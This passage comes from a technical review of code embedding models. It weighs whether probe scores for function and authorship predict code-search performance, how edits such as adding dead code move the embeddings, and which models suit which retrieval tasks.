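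| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tag probe and same-problem search | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Author probe and same-author search | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| Tag probe and author probe | −0.47 | −0.80 to 0.08 |
| Same-problem and same-author search | −0.93 | −0.98 to −0.79 |

The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the models as independent, but three of them are different sizes of the same Qwen3 model and three others come from OpenAI.

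The seven models with the best tag-probe scores are also the seven that did best at same-problem search. Within that group, though, tag-probe scores did not predict search scores (a correlation of −0.06). There was little to predict, since five of the seven have search scores between 0.985 and 0.996. The author probe was more informative, with correlations of 0.97 within the better half of the table and 0.78 within the worse half.

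Models with similar tag-probe scores can differ greatly at retrieval. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, on either side of the border between the halves, have tag scores of 0.454 and 0.451, but the Qwen model found a solution to the same problem in 94% of searches and the Llama model in 14%. Doubao and BGE-M3 also have similar author-probe scores, 0.92 and 0.93, but their same-author search scores are 0.60 and 0.96.

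Each probe also uses the same programs as the search it is compared to. The tag probe and the same-problem search use Codeforces programs, and both author tests use Code Jam programs. These correlations can't show whether a probe on contest code would predict search in a company's own repositories.

### Is there a trade-off between function and style?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the two axes compete, so that "optimization for one property inherently compromises the other", and that no single embedding will serve every purpose. The probes are weak evidence for this. Their correlation is −0.47, with an interval that includes zero, and when the three languages are taken separately, only Java's interval excludes zero. The paper also notes that no model is among the five best for both tags and authors in any language. The top fives of two unrelated rankings of 14 models would have no overlap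 about 6% of the time, and in Python, Doubao missed being in both by 0.003.

Doubao is the main counterexample. It has the highest average tag score of the 14 models, and its author score of 0.92 is far above those of the Qwen3 models. One vector can evidently hold both tag and author information in a form that a small network can decode.

The trade-off is much clearer in search, and a simple model shows why. Suppose an embedding joins a unit vector $f$ for function to a unit vector $s$ for style, with weights that depend on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

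$$v = \big(\sqrt{\alpha}\,f,\ \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,s\big), \qquad \cos(v, v') = \alpha\, f \cdot f' + (1-\alpha)\, s \cdot s'$$

The nearest neighbours are programs with the same function when $\alpha$ is near 1 and programs in the same style when it is near 0. A probe can decode both function and style at almost any $\alpha$, because training can scale up whichever part the probe needs. Search can therefore show a strong trade-off between the two even when probing shows a weak one, and in this model the trade-off in search doesn't require any loss of information. A single embedding could serve both purposes, with a different weighting learned for each task.

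The correlation of −0.93 also reflects a gap between two kinds of model more than a smooth trade-off. Among the seven models that did worst at same-problem search, the correlation between scores on the two searches is 0.06. Among the other seven it is −0.73, but only −0.09 without Doubao. Size does not explain the gap. When Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, its score for function rose from 0.942 to 0.991 and its score for authorship fell from 0.413 to 0.323, but Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B is just as large and is at the opposite extreme. Training seems a likelier explanation, though the study doesn't vary it separately.

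The tests differ in more than function and style, because the same-problem search always crosses programming languages and the same-author search never does. A model could group solutions well within each language and still fail to match them across languages. *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) tested 17 models on searches within one language. In a search of about 75,000 Python solutions from CodeNet, 63% of UniXcoder's top 50 results solved the same problem as the query. That search is easier because each query has 299 right answers instead of two, but a model whose vectors ignored function would have scored only about 0.4%.

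Authorship is also a narrow measure of implementation fidelity. Contest programmers often paste the same block of imports and shortcuts into every solution. Sun and colleagues removed input handling and other scaffolding from the Codeforces programs but don't describe doing the same for Code Jam, so a model could match many programs to their authors by the pasted text.

Still, two other studies found a similar tension in different data. In Yin and colleagues' tests, clone detection worked best at almost exactly the layers where the syntax probe did worst. Venuta and colleagues found it when comparing searches for solutions to the same problem with searches for near-copies. The scores below are the percentage of correct programs among the top 50 results in Java.

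| Model | Same problem (CodeNet) | Type 3 clones (BigCloneBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99 | 38 |
| CodeXEmbed-2B | 94 | 29 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 18 | 66 |
| CodeT5-base | 25 | 70 |

They suggest that the stronger models discard the wording needed to recognise a near-copy. But the scoring may explain part of the reversal. A result counts as correct only if BigCloneBench labels that pair as Type 3. If Qwen3 returns a function that does the same task in different words, as its developers would want, the result counts as an error.

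### Which edits move the vectors

The next table shows the average shifts over all 14 models, then the shifts for two models that did almost equally well at same-problem search. An edit is small if it changes up to a third of the program's blocks (roughly, its statements) and large if it changes more than two thirds.

| Edit | Small, all models | Large, all models | Large, Qwen3-8B | Large, Jina |
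|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow, such as `for` to `while` | 1.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| Data and declarations | 1.5 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Names, layout and comments | 3.3 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Helper functions added or removed | 2.8 | 13.5 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| Dead code added | 3.4 | 17.1 | 8.7 | 27.2 |

Control-flow edits moved the vectors least in every model. Among large edits, dead code moved them most in 13 of the 14 models. Among small edits, changing names, layout and comments moved them most in eight models. Sun and colleagues say that dead code and changes to helper functions are consistently the most disruptive, but this holds only for the large edits.

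They interpret the small effect of control-flow edits as a sign that the models have abstracted control flow away, but shared vocabulary could also explain it. The size of an edit depends on how many blocks it touches, not how many words it replaces. A `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop keeps most of its names and operators, whereas dead code adds new words unrelated to the task.

The paper also uses the shifts to explain the search results, saying that embeddings from models that are good at same-problem search shift less when the code is edited. For changes to helper functions, the average shift was 5.5 in the five best models and 11.5 in the five worst. But E5-Base's average shift was less than half of CodeR's, and ada-002's was about as small as any model's, though neither E5-Base nor ada-002 is good at same-problem search. Across all 14 models, the correlation between average shift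 and same-problem search performance is −0.53, or −0.41 without UniXcoder, and neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

Raw shifts are hard to compare between models because some models, such as CodeBERT, place all their vectors close together. A shift of 3 could be negligible in one model and larger than the distance between unrelated programs in another. Dividing each shift by the typical distance between unrelated programs would make the comparison fair.

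Comparing edits within one model avoids this problem, and the results support the claim that models with similar search scores can respond differently to the same edit. In Jina's model, adding a large amount of dead code moved the vector about three times as far as large changes to names and layout. In Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the two effects were nearly equal.

A shift matters to a search tool only if it changes the ranking, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure ranking changes. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) measured how behaviour-preserving edits affect trained clone detectors. Detectors with similar scores on the original code could perform very differently after the same edits. On BigCloneBench, a detector called Toma lost most of its performance under a light set of edits, while CodeBERT lost a smaller share.

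Venuta and colleagues had a small language model rewrite Java and Python programs in a cleaner style with explanatory comments. When they rewrote both the queries and the collection, the share of correct results rose from 20% to 48% for Code Llama on Java, but only from 87% to 92% for CodeXEmbed. They credit the more consistent style, but much of the gain probably comes from the new comments, which describe what the code does. When they removed the comments from the rewritten Java code, CodeXEmbed's score fell to 72%, below its score on the original programs.

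### Do other studies agree?

For code, *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model* (2024) gives probe and search scores for four models fine-tuned on code search. Its probes use the four tasks from Karmakar and Robbes's pilot. The search column shows mean reciprocal rank times 100, and the other columns show probe accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Code search | Length | Syntax node | Complexity | Misspelled types |
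|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 70.2 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 29.0 | 85.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 72.1 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 31.7 | 87.3 |
| UniXcoder | 74.4 | 49.9 | 10.2 | 34.7 | 88.9 |
| CoLSBERT | 77.0 | 61.2 | 88.1 | 34.4 | 95.4 |

Two probes, for code length and misspelled types, ranked the four models in the same order as search did. Neither property has much to do with what a program does. The syntax probe did not predict search performance, since UniXcoder came second in search with a syntax score barely above the 5% expected from guessing. With only four models, any one probe has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the search order by luck. CoLSBERT has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as any of the others, so it may be better at most things.

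A better model tends to do better on both probes and applications even if the probed property plays no role, which is a problem for every study of this kind. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tried to control for this in 32 language models. They probed for the grammatical structure of English sentences, then checked whether each model gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. None of their three syntax probes explained more than about 5% of the variation between models. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena correlated significantly with the probes. A control probe trained on word similarity, which should be irrelevant, also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests.

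Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used probe scores to predict how well 25 language models would do on six English tasks after fine-tuning. Predictions from three well-chosen scores had errors 40% to 80% smaller than predictions from random numbers. However, they chose those three from more than 95,000 possible combinations of 84 candidates. They also made 20 of the 25 models by training copies of four others on scrambled text to damage them. Such damage should lower both probe scores and task performance, so the prediction is easier than choosing between good models.

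Older results on sentence embeddings are mixed too. *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (2019) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between probes and applications across 11 encoders, but warned that application scores might reflect superficial features such as sentence length. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) found that the correlations varied across languages, with little or no systematic pattern.

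The high correlations that Sun and colleagues found are less surprising because their probes and searches use the same vectors and the same programs. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared a probe on hidden states with the model's output.

### Choosing a model

The Qwen3 models, CodeR, Voyage-code-3 and Jina's model are clearly better than the lower half of the table at finding code that does the same job, especially in another language. The differences among the best of them are too small to matter, so they can be chosen for speed and robustness. Venuta and colleagues measured the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at about eight times the speed of the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model scored 93% on a hard set of Java contest problems, compared with 98% for the larger.

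An older, smaller encoder or a text-based tool may do better at finding copied code that someone has lightly changed. Sun and colleagues' authorship results suggest a similar choice for tracing where code came from. These scores are a poor basis for choosing a model to catch small bugs, because none of the five tests measures whether a model can tell correct code from a slightly broken copy. Leading models often failed to do this in *ExecRetrieval*.

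Probe scores are most relevant when a team plans to train a classifier on the embeddings, since the classifier can reweight the vector just as a probe does. For plain similarity search, testing retrieval directly takes less work and is more reliable. A team with enough labelled programs to train a probe can instead run the search on them without any training, and can add edited and broken copies of its own code to the collection.
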